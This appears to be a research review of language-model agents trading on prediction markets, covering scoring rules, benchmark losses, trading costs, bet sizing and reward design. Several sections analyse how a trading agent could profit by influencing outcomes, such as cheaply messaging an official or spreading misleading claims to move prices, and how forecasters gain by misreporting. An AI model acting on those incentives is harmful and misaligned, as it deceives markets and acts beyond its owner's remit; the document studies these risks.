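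Foresight Arena's Alpha Score grades the forecaster against the market, which changes the direction of the stake again. If the event's probability t rises by d, the market's expected Brier score changes by (1 − 2q)d, where q is the price, and the agent's by (1 − 2r)d, where r is its forecast. The expected Alpha Score therefore rises by 2(r − q)d. An agent that forecast 55% when the price was $0.40 gains if the event becomes more likely, just as a trader holding 0.3 of a YES contract would. This stake is tiny, though, and cannot exceed two contracts.

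### Forecasters who act first and report afterwards

All this assumes that the forecaster reports before influencing the event. A forecaster who can influence the event first and then report honestly will state r = t, and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is t(1 − t). The score is worst, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%, and best, at zero, when the outcome is certain. The forecaster therefore gains by making the event more predictable. Starting from 20%, lowering the probability to 10% improves the score from 0.16 to 0.09, while raising it to 30% worsens the score to 0.21. A forecaster with complete control can score zero by either causing or preventing the event, and has no reason to prefer either.

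A forecast can itself change the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of an inflation forecast that leads people to buy goods early, which raises prices. In Chan's "drift" model, the true probability moves a fraction α of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. With a Brier score and α = 0.2, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely gets the best expected score by announcing 90%, which raises the actual chance to 82%. A forecaster who believes it is 20% likely does best by announcing 10%. If α is above one half, the best announcement is always 0% or 100%.

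Chan proves that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which honesty is the single best answer when forecasts have no influence. When forecasts do influence outcomes, honesty is optimal only if the true probability is exactly 50% or the outcome is already certain. The distortion reverses if confident forecasts make events less certain, for example because supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay home on election day.

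Developers can also create this incentive by how they choose among models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers developers who keep whichever version of a predictor made the smallest errors after release. That choice would favor versions whose outputs steer events towards what they predicted, so the paper's design selects versions only by their performance on fixed data. An owner who runs several trading agents and keeps the ones that made money selects them by outcomes after release.

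Proper scoring limits how much an agent can gain by influencing events, but it doesn't remove the incentive. An agent rewarded this way gains mostly by making likely outcomes certain, whereas a trading agent profits most by making unlikely ones happen.

### What ten percentage points are worth to one agent

Zhang and colleagues let an agent put up to $1,500 into any one market. At a price of $0.20, that amount buys 7,500 contracts. Raising the event's probability by ten percentage points would then be worth $750 to the agent, or $666 after Kalshi's standard fee of $84.

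The limit applied to what the agent had paid, so it capped the money at risk but not the number of contracts. An agent that spends $1,500 gets a larger stake in the outcome when the contracts are cheaper.

| Price | Contracts for $1,500 | Value of ten added percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| $0.20 | 7,500 | $750 |
| $0.50 | 3,000 | $300 |
| $0.80 | 1,875 | $187.50 |

Few order books would offer 30,000 contracts at one price, but the same pattern holds for smaller sums. A dollar spent on an unlikely event gives the holder more to gain from each added percentage point of probability than a dollar spent on a likely one.

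Whether influence is worthwhile depends on the money, time and risk it takes. Nobody can shift a national election by ten points for $750. Some contracts, however, depend on one person's choice, such as whether a speaker uses a particular word or an office publishes a document by Friday. A human trader would have to spend time persuading that person and might risk a job or a prosecution, so $750 is a poor reward. A language-model agent can write a message for a few cents, which is less than the $75 that even one added percentage point is worth, though its owner would still face the legal risk.

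The agents in this experiment had an incentive to influence the outcomes they bet on but almost no means of doing so, because the software rejected calls to any tool other than trading, web search and notes. An agent with an email account or a social-media login would have the same incentive and many more ways to act on it.

### Models of traders who can affect the outcome

Economists analysed this incentive long before language models could trade. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) consider a company that runs a market on whether a project will finish on time. The traders are employees who start from different beliefs, receive private information and dislike risk. Each can raise or lower the project's chance of success, at a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the change.

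The basic result is that a trader works for the project exactly when they hold more YES than NO contracts, and against it when they hold more NO. The model also shows how hard each trader works. The equation for each trader's effort simplifies to

cost of the last unit of effort = (trader's estimate − price) / trader's aversion to risk

Among traders who are equally averse to risk, those who believe they have the largest edge therefore bet the most and try hardest to bring about the outcome they bet on.

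Every YES contract has a matching NO contract, so somebody always has the opposite incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the two sides' efforts to influence the outcome generally don't cancel. Suppose an optimist puts a project's chance of success at 40%, a pessimist puts it at 10%, and both are equally averse to risk. The model then gives a market price of about $0.21. The optimist's estimate is 19 cents above the price and the pessimist's is 11 cents below it, so the optimist tries harder to influence the outcome and the project becomes more likely to succeed. If the price were above $0.50, the pessimist would try harder. With two such traders, manipulation makes unlikely events more likely and likely events less so, though never by enough to move the price past $0.50.

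Both sides waste effort working against each other, and the company learns the chance of success only after the market has changed it. Each employee in the model treats the price as fixed and ignores their own effect on it, though that effect matters on real exchanges. The model also gives the two sides equal power to respond. But if one agent holds 7,500 YES contracts and 75 people hold 100 NO contracts each, a ten-point change in the probability is worth $750 to the agent and only $10 to each NO holder, so none of the NO holders has much reason to defend the outcome.

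*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which the traders completely decide the outcome. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, either 0 or 1. Alice trades once with a Hanson-style automated market maker, starting from a price of $0.50, and Bob may or may not trade after her. Then both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. The votes stand for anything people do to decide an event. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his signal.

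A trader who has raised the price always does better by voting 1, and a trader who has lowered it always does better by voting 0. Bob can therefore infer Alice's vote from her trade. Suppose the market uses the logarithmic rule with b = $100, and Alice raises the price to $0.80. If Bob then raises it to $1 and both vote 1, he makes $22.31 and Alice makes $47.00. Their combined profit is $69.31, the most the market's sponsor can lose.

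Alice stops at $0.80 because a higher price would give Bob a reason to vote against her. If she raised the price to $0.90, he would make only $10.54 by voting with her, but $51.08 by voting 0 and moving the price back to $0.50. At $0.80, both choices earn him $22.31. The two can thus share the sponsor's money without an agreement, and Bob's private signal does not affect his vote.

This happens when Bob is sufficiently likely to trade. If he is very unlikely to trade, Alice does best by predicting his honest vote, so her price is a real forecast. Even a small chance that Bob trades can make her price uninformative. Under a Brier-type rule, if Alice thinks Bob's signal is 75% likely to be 1, her price is informative only if the chance that he trades is below about 5%.

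*Trading On A Rigged Game*, the longer paper by Chakraborty and Das, cites Augur as a real system with similar incentives. Augur, a blockchain prediction market, settled contracts by a vote of "reporters" who could also bet on them. Polymarket's UMA vote creates the same incentive for any token holder who also holds the disputed contract. Chakraborty and Das add that the incentive to manipulate is probably weak where each person has little effect on the outcome, as in a large election. Their result also relies on a sponsor who pays for the profits, which is not how Kalshi and Polymarket work.

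A trader who holds a contract on an asset's price can influence the outcome by trading the asset. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models a manipulator who knows nothing about an asset's value but buys a contract that pays if the asset's price ends above a set level. Just before settlement, the manipulator can buy the asset to push its price up. Dealers know how often manipulators trade but can't identify them. If manipulation is common, dealers treat late purchases as uninformative and barely raise the price, so the manipulator earns most by manipulating only some of the time.

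Ordinary contract buyers lose money in this model even when no manipulator is present. After anyone buys the contract, dealers suspect that a later purchase of the asset may be an attempt to push the price up, so they raise the price less in response. This makes the contract less likely to pay. A manipulator can offset this by buying the asset, but an ordinary buyer loses money to manipulators and the contract's market maker. Dai and colleagues find that a longer period before settlement reduces the manipulator's profit, because ordinary trading has more time to determine which side of the level the price is on.

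### Paying for forecasts without rewarding sabotage

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study how a principal, such as a company that wants to release a product, can pay agents for forecasts without giving them a reason to sabotage the release. They characterise all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition. They also find that, with n agents, a mechanism that never rewards undesirable actions must, in the worst case, pay roughly n times as much as one without that guarantee.

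Suppose the company pays each forecaster a Brier-based amount plus a bonus of one point if the product is released. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still maximizes the expected payment. If a forecaster reports a probability r of release and the chance of release then rises by d, the expected payment changes by d − (1 − 2r)d, or 2rd. This is never negative, so no forecaster can gain by making the release less likely. But the company has to offer the bonus to everyone who might interfere, so the total cost grows with their number, whereas the sponsor's maximum loss in Hanson's market doesn't grow with the number of traders.

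The same remedy would be useless for a trader. Someone who holds 7,500 NO contracts loses a $7,500 payout if the event happens, so offsetting that loss would take a $7,500 bonus, which would cancel the bet.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with a forecaster who cares about the decision based on the forecast. In its example, a mayor will move a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can adjust the payment so that it and the forecaster's outside benefit add up to a proper score, but must know how large that benefit is to do so. An exchange usually doesn't know what its traders stand to gain elsewhere, and no client is paying them for honest forecasts.

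Chan considers paying the forecaster a fixed fee whatever happens, so that it gains nothing by influencing the event. The forecaster would face a penalty if an audit found that its forecast was dishonest, and larger lies would be more likely to be caught. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed fee would also remove the profit, which is the purpose of a trading agent.

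### Whether agents are too small to matter

The usual reply is that real agents have little money, order books are thin, and position limits keep each stake small. Zhang and colleagues make a version of this argument about their own agents. The same argument used to work for human traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, notes that earlier caps on stakes stopped any one participant from moving prices much, but warns that the assumption of individually insignificant traders is "no longer guaranteed to hold". Even a trader with a capped stake or a small account can profit from influence if it costs little enough.

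An agent's incentive to influence the event depends on whether N × d exceeds the cost of doing so, not on the agent's size relative to the market, which determines its price impact. A small intervention can produce a large d when the result is close. If bitcoin is trading almost exactly at the level that decides a contract, a price change of a few hundredths of a percent can turn an even chance into near certainty.

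Evidence from Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract suggests that traders have manipulated the bitcoin price to profit from their contracts. A typical round involved about 105,000 one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Dai and colleagues found bursts of bitcoin orders on Binance just before settlement, and identified 821 accounts that gained $8.2 million over two months in the rounds with the most suspicious orders. They inferred who the manipulators were from profits, without direct evidence of intent, and did not identify any of them as language-model agents. Still, the result suggests that a small contract market can give traders a reason to disturb a much larger one.

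Limits on each account are also less effective if one person controls many accounts. Suppose an owner runs 100 agents under the limits above, and each buys 7,500 contracts at $0.20. A gain of ten percentage points is then worth $75,000 in total, and the owner has to pay for the influence only once. Sempere and Lawsen describe a related trick on forecasting sites, where a user could create puppet accounts that make bad forecasts to make the main account look better by comparison.

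If the 100 agents instead have different owners but use the same model, they may well buy the same contracts when they read similar news, but each still gains only $750. An expensive attempt at influence would not be worth it for any of them, and each would be better off if another agent paid for it. Actions that take little effort could still add up. If each agent separately contacted the same official or posted the same argument, together they could have an effect that none of them had planned. There is little direct evidence for this. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an essay on how market prices affect public behaviour, argues that AI systems can make reactions to prices faster, more widespread and more alike, but it labels its strongest claims speculative.

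Limited liquidity is the best reason to doubt that large groups of agents would have large combined stakes. The 100 agents need someone to sell them 750,000 contracts. As they buy, they push up the price and lose their edge, and in a thin market the order book runs out long before they reach their limits. Large combined stakes are possible mainly in busy markets such as sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices, where outcomes are usually hard to influence unless the contract depends on a single reading, person or ruling.

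The reply therefore works for a hobbyist's agent that has a small account and can only trade and search. It is much weaker when the owner has many accounts, or when changing a contract's outcome would cost less than the position would gain.

### Selling before the result

A trader who plans to sell early doesn't need to affect the event. If the price of the 7,500 contracts rises from $0.20 to $0.30, the agent can sell them for a profit of $750 before fees. A rise of ten percentage points in the event's true probability would add the same amount to the contracts' expected value, but the price can rise just because other traders believe the event has become more likely, even if it hasn't.

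Zhang and colleagues told their agents in the prompt that they could make money by betting on an outcome and holding to settlement, or by trading on price movements and selling before the result. Neither approach requires deception, since an agent can sell after accurate news has moved the price. But an agent that plans to sell can profit as much from a misleading claim as from a true one, if other traders believe it. Sempere and Lawsen cite polls from 2017 that observers suspected were faked at least partly to move prices on PredictIt, an American political betting exchange.

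Selling early depends on finding buyers. In the temperature market described earlier, the listed bids covered only 450 contracts, so an agent trying to sell 7,500 would soon run out of bids. Selling is easier in a busy market, but a large holder in a thin one may have to wait for settlement, which brings back the incentive to influence the event or the ruling.

Forecasters who report more than once can also gain by misleading others. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert takes a measurement on Sunday, the public takes one on Monday, and the expert takes another on Tuesday. Each measurement is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has one that is too high and one that is too low can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the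 public will know the answer on Monday, leaving the expert nothing to add. If the expert hides or misreports Sunday's measurement, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer on Tuesday.

Ban also studied forecasters whose information follows normal or lognormal distributions. In those settings, honest forecasting is never the best strategy under the Brier score for someone who will forecast again. Proper scoring still makes honesty the best strategy for the final forecast, so the expert has a reason to correct any earlier misreport before the outcome is known, while a trader who has sold every contract does not.

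## Whether language-model agents earn money on prediction markets

Zhang and colleagues report that the six language models in *Prediction Arena* together lost $14,368 in eight weeks on Kalshi, or 24% of the $60,000 they started with.

| Model | Return by 14 February | Return by 9 March | Trades | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
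| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

An agent can lose money because its forecasts are worse than the market's, because it bets too much on the wrong trades, or because spreads and fees exceed its edge. Zhang and colleagues don't report total fees or the amounts staked, so it is impossible to work out exactly how much each cause contributed to these losses. Simulated tests by other researchers help separate the causes.

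### Six agents on Kalshi

The test mostly measured weather forecasting. Only five of the 29 market series concerned the weather, but weather contracts settle often and made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. Grok 4.20 won 53.3% of its weather positions and Grok 4.1 Fast won 15.8%. We can't conclude much from these results about how the same models would do on elections or economic data.

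The 700 settled positions also contain less information than 700 independent bets would, because one wrong forecast can cause losses on several contracts at once. On 11 February, Grok 4.20's account fell by 9% in about five hours when several related positions settled against it.

Five days earlier, that account had been up 15.5% after 17 straight days of correct predictions. The same model had also made 10.9% with real money on 112 trades in a 23-day run before the test began. It finished the main test down 20%, although those earlier results alone would have suggested that it could beat the market.

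Zhang and colleagues conclude that some models did better than others mainly because they were more accurate. They base this on the share of positions that won and on how often a model's first purchase in a market was right. Models that won a larger share of their settled positions did have better final returns, except for GLM 4.7, which lost the least but won only 30.9%. But profit also depends on the price paid. An agent that wins 30% of the time makes money if it pays $0.20 per contract and loses heavily if it pays $0.50. The amount of research a model did had no clear relationship with its results.

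Four newer models also traded for three days in March with simulated money. GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on Kalshi from five trades, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues cite the 6.02% gain in their abstract. The simulated orders always filled, whereas the exchange often rejected the real-money agents' orders because nobody was offering contracts at that price. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three days is too short to draw any statistical conclusion, so the gains are not evidence that these models can trade profitably.

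### Why the Polymarket losses look smaller

The six original models also traded real money on Polymarket from 9 February to 9 March and lost an average of 1.1%, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. Zhang and colleagues infer from this difference that a platform's design strongly affects which models succeed.

The reported 22.6% loss since 9 February is hard to reconcile with the other reported results. The average Kalshi account was down 13.8% by 14 February and 24.0% by the end, so it fell 11.8% between those dates, from about $8,620 to $7,605. To lose 22.6% from 9 February, it would have had to hold about $9,830 that day and lose 12% in the next five days. That is unlikely, since Gemini 3 Pro had been losing steadily since mid-January and Grok 4.1 Fast had its two worst sessions on 2 and 5 February. The 22.6% looks more like a loss over the whole test. The true loss over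 the four weeks from 9 February was probably somewhat more than 12%.

That is still much worse than 1.1%, but the agents also traded less on Polymarket. They made 481 trades there in four weeks, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi in eight weeks. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades on Polymarket, and an account that stays in cash loses nothing. To compare the platforms fairly, we would need the return on the money the agents staked.

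Grok 4.20 lost 1.85% on Polymarket despite winning 71.4% of the time, the highest win rate in the study. It made only 18 trades there, and the win rate could come from as few as five wins out of seven. The agents could choose their own markets on Polymarket, so the difference between the platforms may come from the kinds of contracts they traded.

### Simulated trading

Other researchers have tested models without real money, by calculating what each order would have earned at recorded prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide simulated money among ten Polymarket contracts each day. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models the news and the order books for thousands of Polymarket contracts. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li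 and Fan, 2026) tested four models released between June and September 2026.

| Test | Contracts | How orders filled | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, by Yu and colleagues | 10 on Polymarket, August to October 2025 | At the quoted price, with no trading costs | −57.6% to +20.5%; 4 of 21 models made a profit |
| PredictionMarketBench, by Arora and Malpani | 33 on Kalshi, January 2026 | Against recorded order books, with fees | −2.8% for the one model tested |
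| PolyBench, by Cheng and colleagues | 5,097 on Polymarket, February 2026 | Against recorded offers, without fees | −25.2% to +17.6%; 2 of 7 models made a profit |
| ForecastGym, by Tao and colleagues | 144 on both exchanges, September 2026 | At the recorded price plus half the spread, with Kalshi's fee | −5.7% to −3.7% if held to settlement; no model made a profit |

Only Tao and colleagues give confidence intervals for their returns. In PolyBench, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had the highest return, 17.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 6.2%. We can roughly estimate the uncertainty in these returns because Cheng and colleagues also report a Sharpe ratio for each model, here the average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Multiplying this ratio by the square root of the number of trades gives the number of standard errors between the average return and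 zero.

MiMo's ratio of average return to standard deviation was 0.02. Even if it traded all 5,097 contracts, its average return was only about 1.4 standard errors above zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2. Gemini's ratio was 0.01, so its profit is even less certain. Both profits could easily be luck, especially since the largest gains came from a few long shots that returned more than 1,000%. The losses of the three worst models are much clearer, with ratios between −0.17 and −0.22. PolyBench's annualized yield of 4,067% for MiMo is best ignored because it extrapolates trades that lasted days to a full year.

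The profits in LiveTradeBench are no more convincing as evidence of trading skill. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made 20.5%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, lost 40.3%. With 21 models trading the same ten contracts for 50 days, one of them may well have made 20.5% by chance.

Prophet Arena, an earlier benchmark in which every agent lost money, fits the same pattern. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its leading models matched the market's forecasts but failed to break even. Cheng and colleagues note that Prophet Arena leaves out order books and the cost of executing trades, so its returns are also simulated.

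Another weakness of simulations that replay past events is that a web search run after the event can reveal the result. Tao and colleagues tested this by repeating their searches for 60 questions after settlement and telling the search services to return only earlier pages. One service's results still all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash got a Brier score of 0.080 using those results, compared with 0.224 using results saved in advance from the same queries. A replay is trustworthy only if the researchers saved the evidence before the event, as in ForecastGym and PolyBench.

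### Trading costs

The agents in Prediction Arena were takers, and Zhang and colleagues say the spread between bid and ask was often 2 to 5 cents. Suppose the best bid is $0.47 and the best ask is $0.50. An agent that buys one contract and sells it an hour later at unchanged prices loses 3 cents on the spread and about 3.5 cents in fees, a total of 13% of the purchase price. If it holds the contract to settlement, it pays only one fee and half the spread, about 3.25 cents or 6.5%.

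Selling early roughly doubles the trading cost because the agent pays the spread twice. Early exits made up between 51% and 83% of each model's activity, and for most models these exits lost money on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents sold winning positions too soon or held losing ones too long, but paying the spread twice would also produce these losses.

The six agents lost an average of $4.93 per trade. At a cost of 6.5%, an agent would lose that much, on average, on each $76 trade in a fairly priced contract. Since the agents could put up to $1,500 into one market, costs could plausibly account for a large part of the losses. Foresight Arena also supports this explanation. It collected probability forecasts from nearly the same set of models in the same months, and its three best models forecast about as well as the market. A trader with forecasts of that quality would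 break even before costs.

Among the five models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, the two that traded most lost the most. Grok 4.1 Fast traded least of all six but lost the most, about $24 per trade. Trading costs alone would explain that loss only if its average trade were about $370.

In PredictionMarketBench, Arora and Malpani compared GPT-4.1 nano with a program that occasionally bought or sold one to three contracts at random. Each started with $1,000 for each of the four events. The model lost $110.62 and the random program lost $5.13. The model lost more in total because it traded 25 times as many contracts, 2,077 compared with 83. It lost 5.3 cents per contract, while the random program lost 6.2 cents.

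A simple price rule made $66.68 on the same four events. It bought when a contract fell well below its recent average price, sold when it rose well above it, and mostly posted standing offers, on which Kalshi charges a quarter of the fee it charges on other orders. But $64.10 of the profit came from the bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence that the rule would keep working.

Tao and colleagues' results also look much like what trading costs alone would produce. Their program bet $1 on the side a model favored whenever the model's forecast differed from the market price by more than five percentage points. The table shows the average profit per dollar bet, with 95% intervals.

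| Model | Sold at the next update | Held to settlement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −13.8¢ (−23.4 to −2.5) | −5.7¢ (−28.7 to +19.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −12.4¢ (−20.7 to −3.6) | −3.7¢ (−23.7 to +18.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −12.7¢ (−23.2 to −0.4) | −3.8¢ (−28.4 to +25.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −10.9¢ (−20.8 to +0.8) | −5.4¢ (−28.1 to +20.4) |

If a typical contract cost $0.50 and had a 2-cent spread, the costs would be about 5.5 cents per dollar for a position held to settlement and 11 cents for one sold early, which is close to the actual losses. Tao and colleagues explain the losses from early selling differently, though both explanations could be true. They point out that when a model's estimate differed from the price, the price tended to move further from the estimate.

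The intervals for positions held to settlement are so wide that the data are as compatible with a profit of 19 cents per dollar as with a loss of 28 cents. Narrowing them to about plus or minus 5 cents would require about 3,300 questions instead of 144.

When Cheng and colleagues repeated their simulation with base stakes from $10 to $1,000, the returns of both profitable models shrank at larger stakes because their orders used up the best offers. Gemini 3 Flash's profit fell first, while MiMo's held up until the base stake reached about $500. An agent that makes money with $10 orders may therefore be unable to scale up enough to cover its running costs.

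### Forecasting errors

In LiveTradeBench, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and the median loss was 22%. Trading costs can't explain these results, because Yu and colleagues didn't charge any. A model that moved its money at random between fairly priced contracts would have broken even on average.

These 17 losses are not independent evidence, because all the models read similar news about the same ten contracts. On 13 October, for example, most of them switched from NO to YES on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, and didn't profit from it. To check whether the models were merely guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each model had acted several days late. The delay lowered returns on Polymarket by up to about two percentage points. This suggests that the models did respond to relevant news, though the benefit was tiny compared with their losses.

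A group of agents that traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money, had similar results. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that these agents lost $217,000 in seven weeks at a standard fee rate and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Futures aren't event contracts, but this is one of the few cases where researchers have published the loss both with and without fees.

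The models tested in PolyBench were overconfident. Their average stated confidence was between 81% and 87%, while the share of their predictions that came true ranged from 43% to 75%. Trinity-Large, a model from Arcee AI, had the largest gap, with an average confidence of 87% and 43% of its predictions correct. The models were about as confident in every subject area, but three of the better performers did well on politics and lost heavily on cryptocurrency prices, where past news is little help in predicting the next move.

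Tao and colleagues give the most detailed account of why models forecast worse than the market. All four of their models read the same saved search results and never saw the market price. The models' final forecasts had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market. On ordinary sports bets, which made up more than half the sample, their scores were within 0.004 of the market's. Almost all of the difference came from other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and awards.

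The researchers then had a language model look for the cause of each large error. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecaster had not seen as to misreading the evidence. In one case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Other traders presumably had better sales data.

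Some errors were failures of reasoning. One contract required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and all four models read that limits on the canal allowed at most 226. Three of them estimated the chance at between 43% and 60%, while the market's estimate was 6%. A language model diagnosed the errors, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but they suggest that a better data source would help many agents more than a better model. Changing the search service altered Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, which is more than the gap of 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models.

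Missing information is especially costly for a trading agent. An agent that knows less than the market will disagree with it most on the questions where the agent has missed something important, and it will mistake that disagreement for an edge.

### Bet sizes

Wang and colleagues calculated the returns under five betting rules using the same forecasts, taken from 59 decisions to trade that their system, Raven-Agent, made in live use on Polymarket. Raven-Agent uses a language model to estimate probabilities and ordinary code to make the trading decisions, which the model cannot override.

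| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the edge exceeds five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Filters, with $10 per trade | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Filters, with quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

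Here "edge" means the gap between the agent's forecast and the price. The filters rejected trades if the prices were out of date, the model's confidence was low, too few contracts were available, or the agent already had too much money at stake on the same event.

Staking in proportion to the edge puts nine times as much money on a 45-point disagreement with the market as on a 5-point one. If the largest disagreements are mostly the agent's mistakes, most of the money is staked on those mistakes.

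Raven-Agent probably made one of its trades without knowing the current price of oil. On 20 March, the market gave crude oil a 65% chance of reaching $100 by the end of the month, while the agent gave it 18%. The agent relied on a note that conflict had pushed oil above $70, which it considered far from $100. But traders would hardly give a 65% chance of reaching $100 within 11 days if oil were still near $70. The agent's apparent edge was 47 percentage points, and even its cautious rule recommended staking 18% of its money.

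Quarter-Kelly means betting a quarter of what the Kelly criterion recommends. This equals the full Kelly stake for a trader who first moves the forecast three quarters of the way to the market price. In the temperature example, a forecast of 55% and a price of $0.40 give a stake of 6.25% instead of 25%, as if the trader believed the chance was 43.75%. The smaller stake protects against overconfidence and makes ruin much less likely.

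Smaller bets can't turn a loss into a profit by themselves. Dividing every stake by four also divides the profit or loss by four, so the return per dollar staked doesn't change. Raven-Agent's return improved from −4.7% to +15.9% because the rule distributed the money differently among the same 42 trades.

Like the rule that lost 55.5%, the quarter-Kelly rule favours large edges, so the difference in their results must come largely from the 16 trades that the filters rejected and from limits on individual stakes. At $10 each, those 16 trades lost $42 of the $160 staked.

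With so few trades, the positive result is weak evidence that the filters and stakes would work again. Wang and colleagues compared five rules on one small set of decisions, and the best of five can easily look good by luck. They valued unsettled contracts at the current market price. The interval also treats the trades as independent, though contracts on the same news can win or lose together. When they added 90 trades from an earlier version and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%.

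The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329. Even the trades that passed the filters scored 0.258, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. There is stronger evidence that bad bet sizing can do great damage, since the same forecasts lost five times as much under one simple sizing rule as under another.

Sizing errors also appear in Prediction Arena. GLM 4.7's largest gain from a settled position was $18.24 and its largest loss was $367.80. Grok 4.20 lost $927.64 on a single bet outside its usual weather markets. Some models won more than 80% of the time when they added to an existing position, while others won less than 40%.

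Barton and colleagues found a related pattern in their cryptocurrency agents, which typically used five times leverage whether the market was calm or volatile. They attributed the amount of leverage mainly to a risk setting chosen by the user. Agents that stated beforehand what price move would wipe out their position were wiped out more often than those that didn't. This suggests that prompting a model to think about risk is a poor substitute for limits in the software.

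Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% in Prediction Arena but gained 80% in Gu and colleagues' much smaller Kalshi pilot, where a program sized and placed the orders. The tests also covered different markets and dates, so we can't attribute the whole difference to order sizing. Still, the results show that we can't reliably predict an agent's earnings from its model alone.

### What newer models may have changed

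The rankings of individual models are out of date. LiveTradeBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, PredictionMarketBench tested one small model, and PolyBench used mostly cheap ones. Prediction Arena used models released before its test began in January 2026. None of these results shows that the best current models would lose money.

The finding that language models forecast worse than the market may not hold for newer models. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast more accurately than the market and returned between 27% and 29%. But Tao and colleagues found that their four models, all released after mid-June 2026, forecast less accurately than the market. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released after the questions had settled, scored 0.208 against the market's 0.176 (lower is better).

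Tao and colleagues did not test those two models, and the models they did test could read only short excerpts from a search service and could not search further. The questions also differed, because the researchers excluded any contract priced below $0.10 or above $0.90. The two results are therefore compatible, since a strong model with good search may beat the market on many questions even if a cheaper one with a fixed set of excerpts does not.

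Giving a model the market price helps its forecasts more than its profits. When Tao and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash see prices and make its own trades, its disagreement with the market fell by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Its trades lost 5.4 cents per dollar, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that moves towards the market price makes smaller mistakes but also has less to gain when it is right.

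A better model doesn't change the spread, the fee or the number of contracts on offer. An agent can pay less by posting standing offers, if its software allows that, and by trading less often. It also has to be more accurate than the other traders, who can use the same new models.

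## What changes when profit is the training reward

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues told the models to make money but did not train them on the results, so eight weeks of losses did not change the models. Reinforcement learning on those results would have made the behavior behind each loss slightly less likely.

### One training step under each reward

To train a model on a forecasting question, a developer has it write several answers and computes a reward for each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across the answers. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

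With a Brier reward, the model ends each answer with a probability, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. Suppose the temperature contract costs $0.40, the true probability is 45%, and the model answers 45% in one attempt and 55% in another. If the event happens, the 55% answer gets a reward of −0.2025 and the 45% answer gets −0.3025, so training reinforces the less accurate answer. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are reversed. Over many such questions, the average reward is 0.01 higher for the 45% answer.

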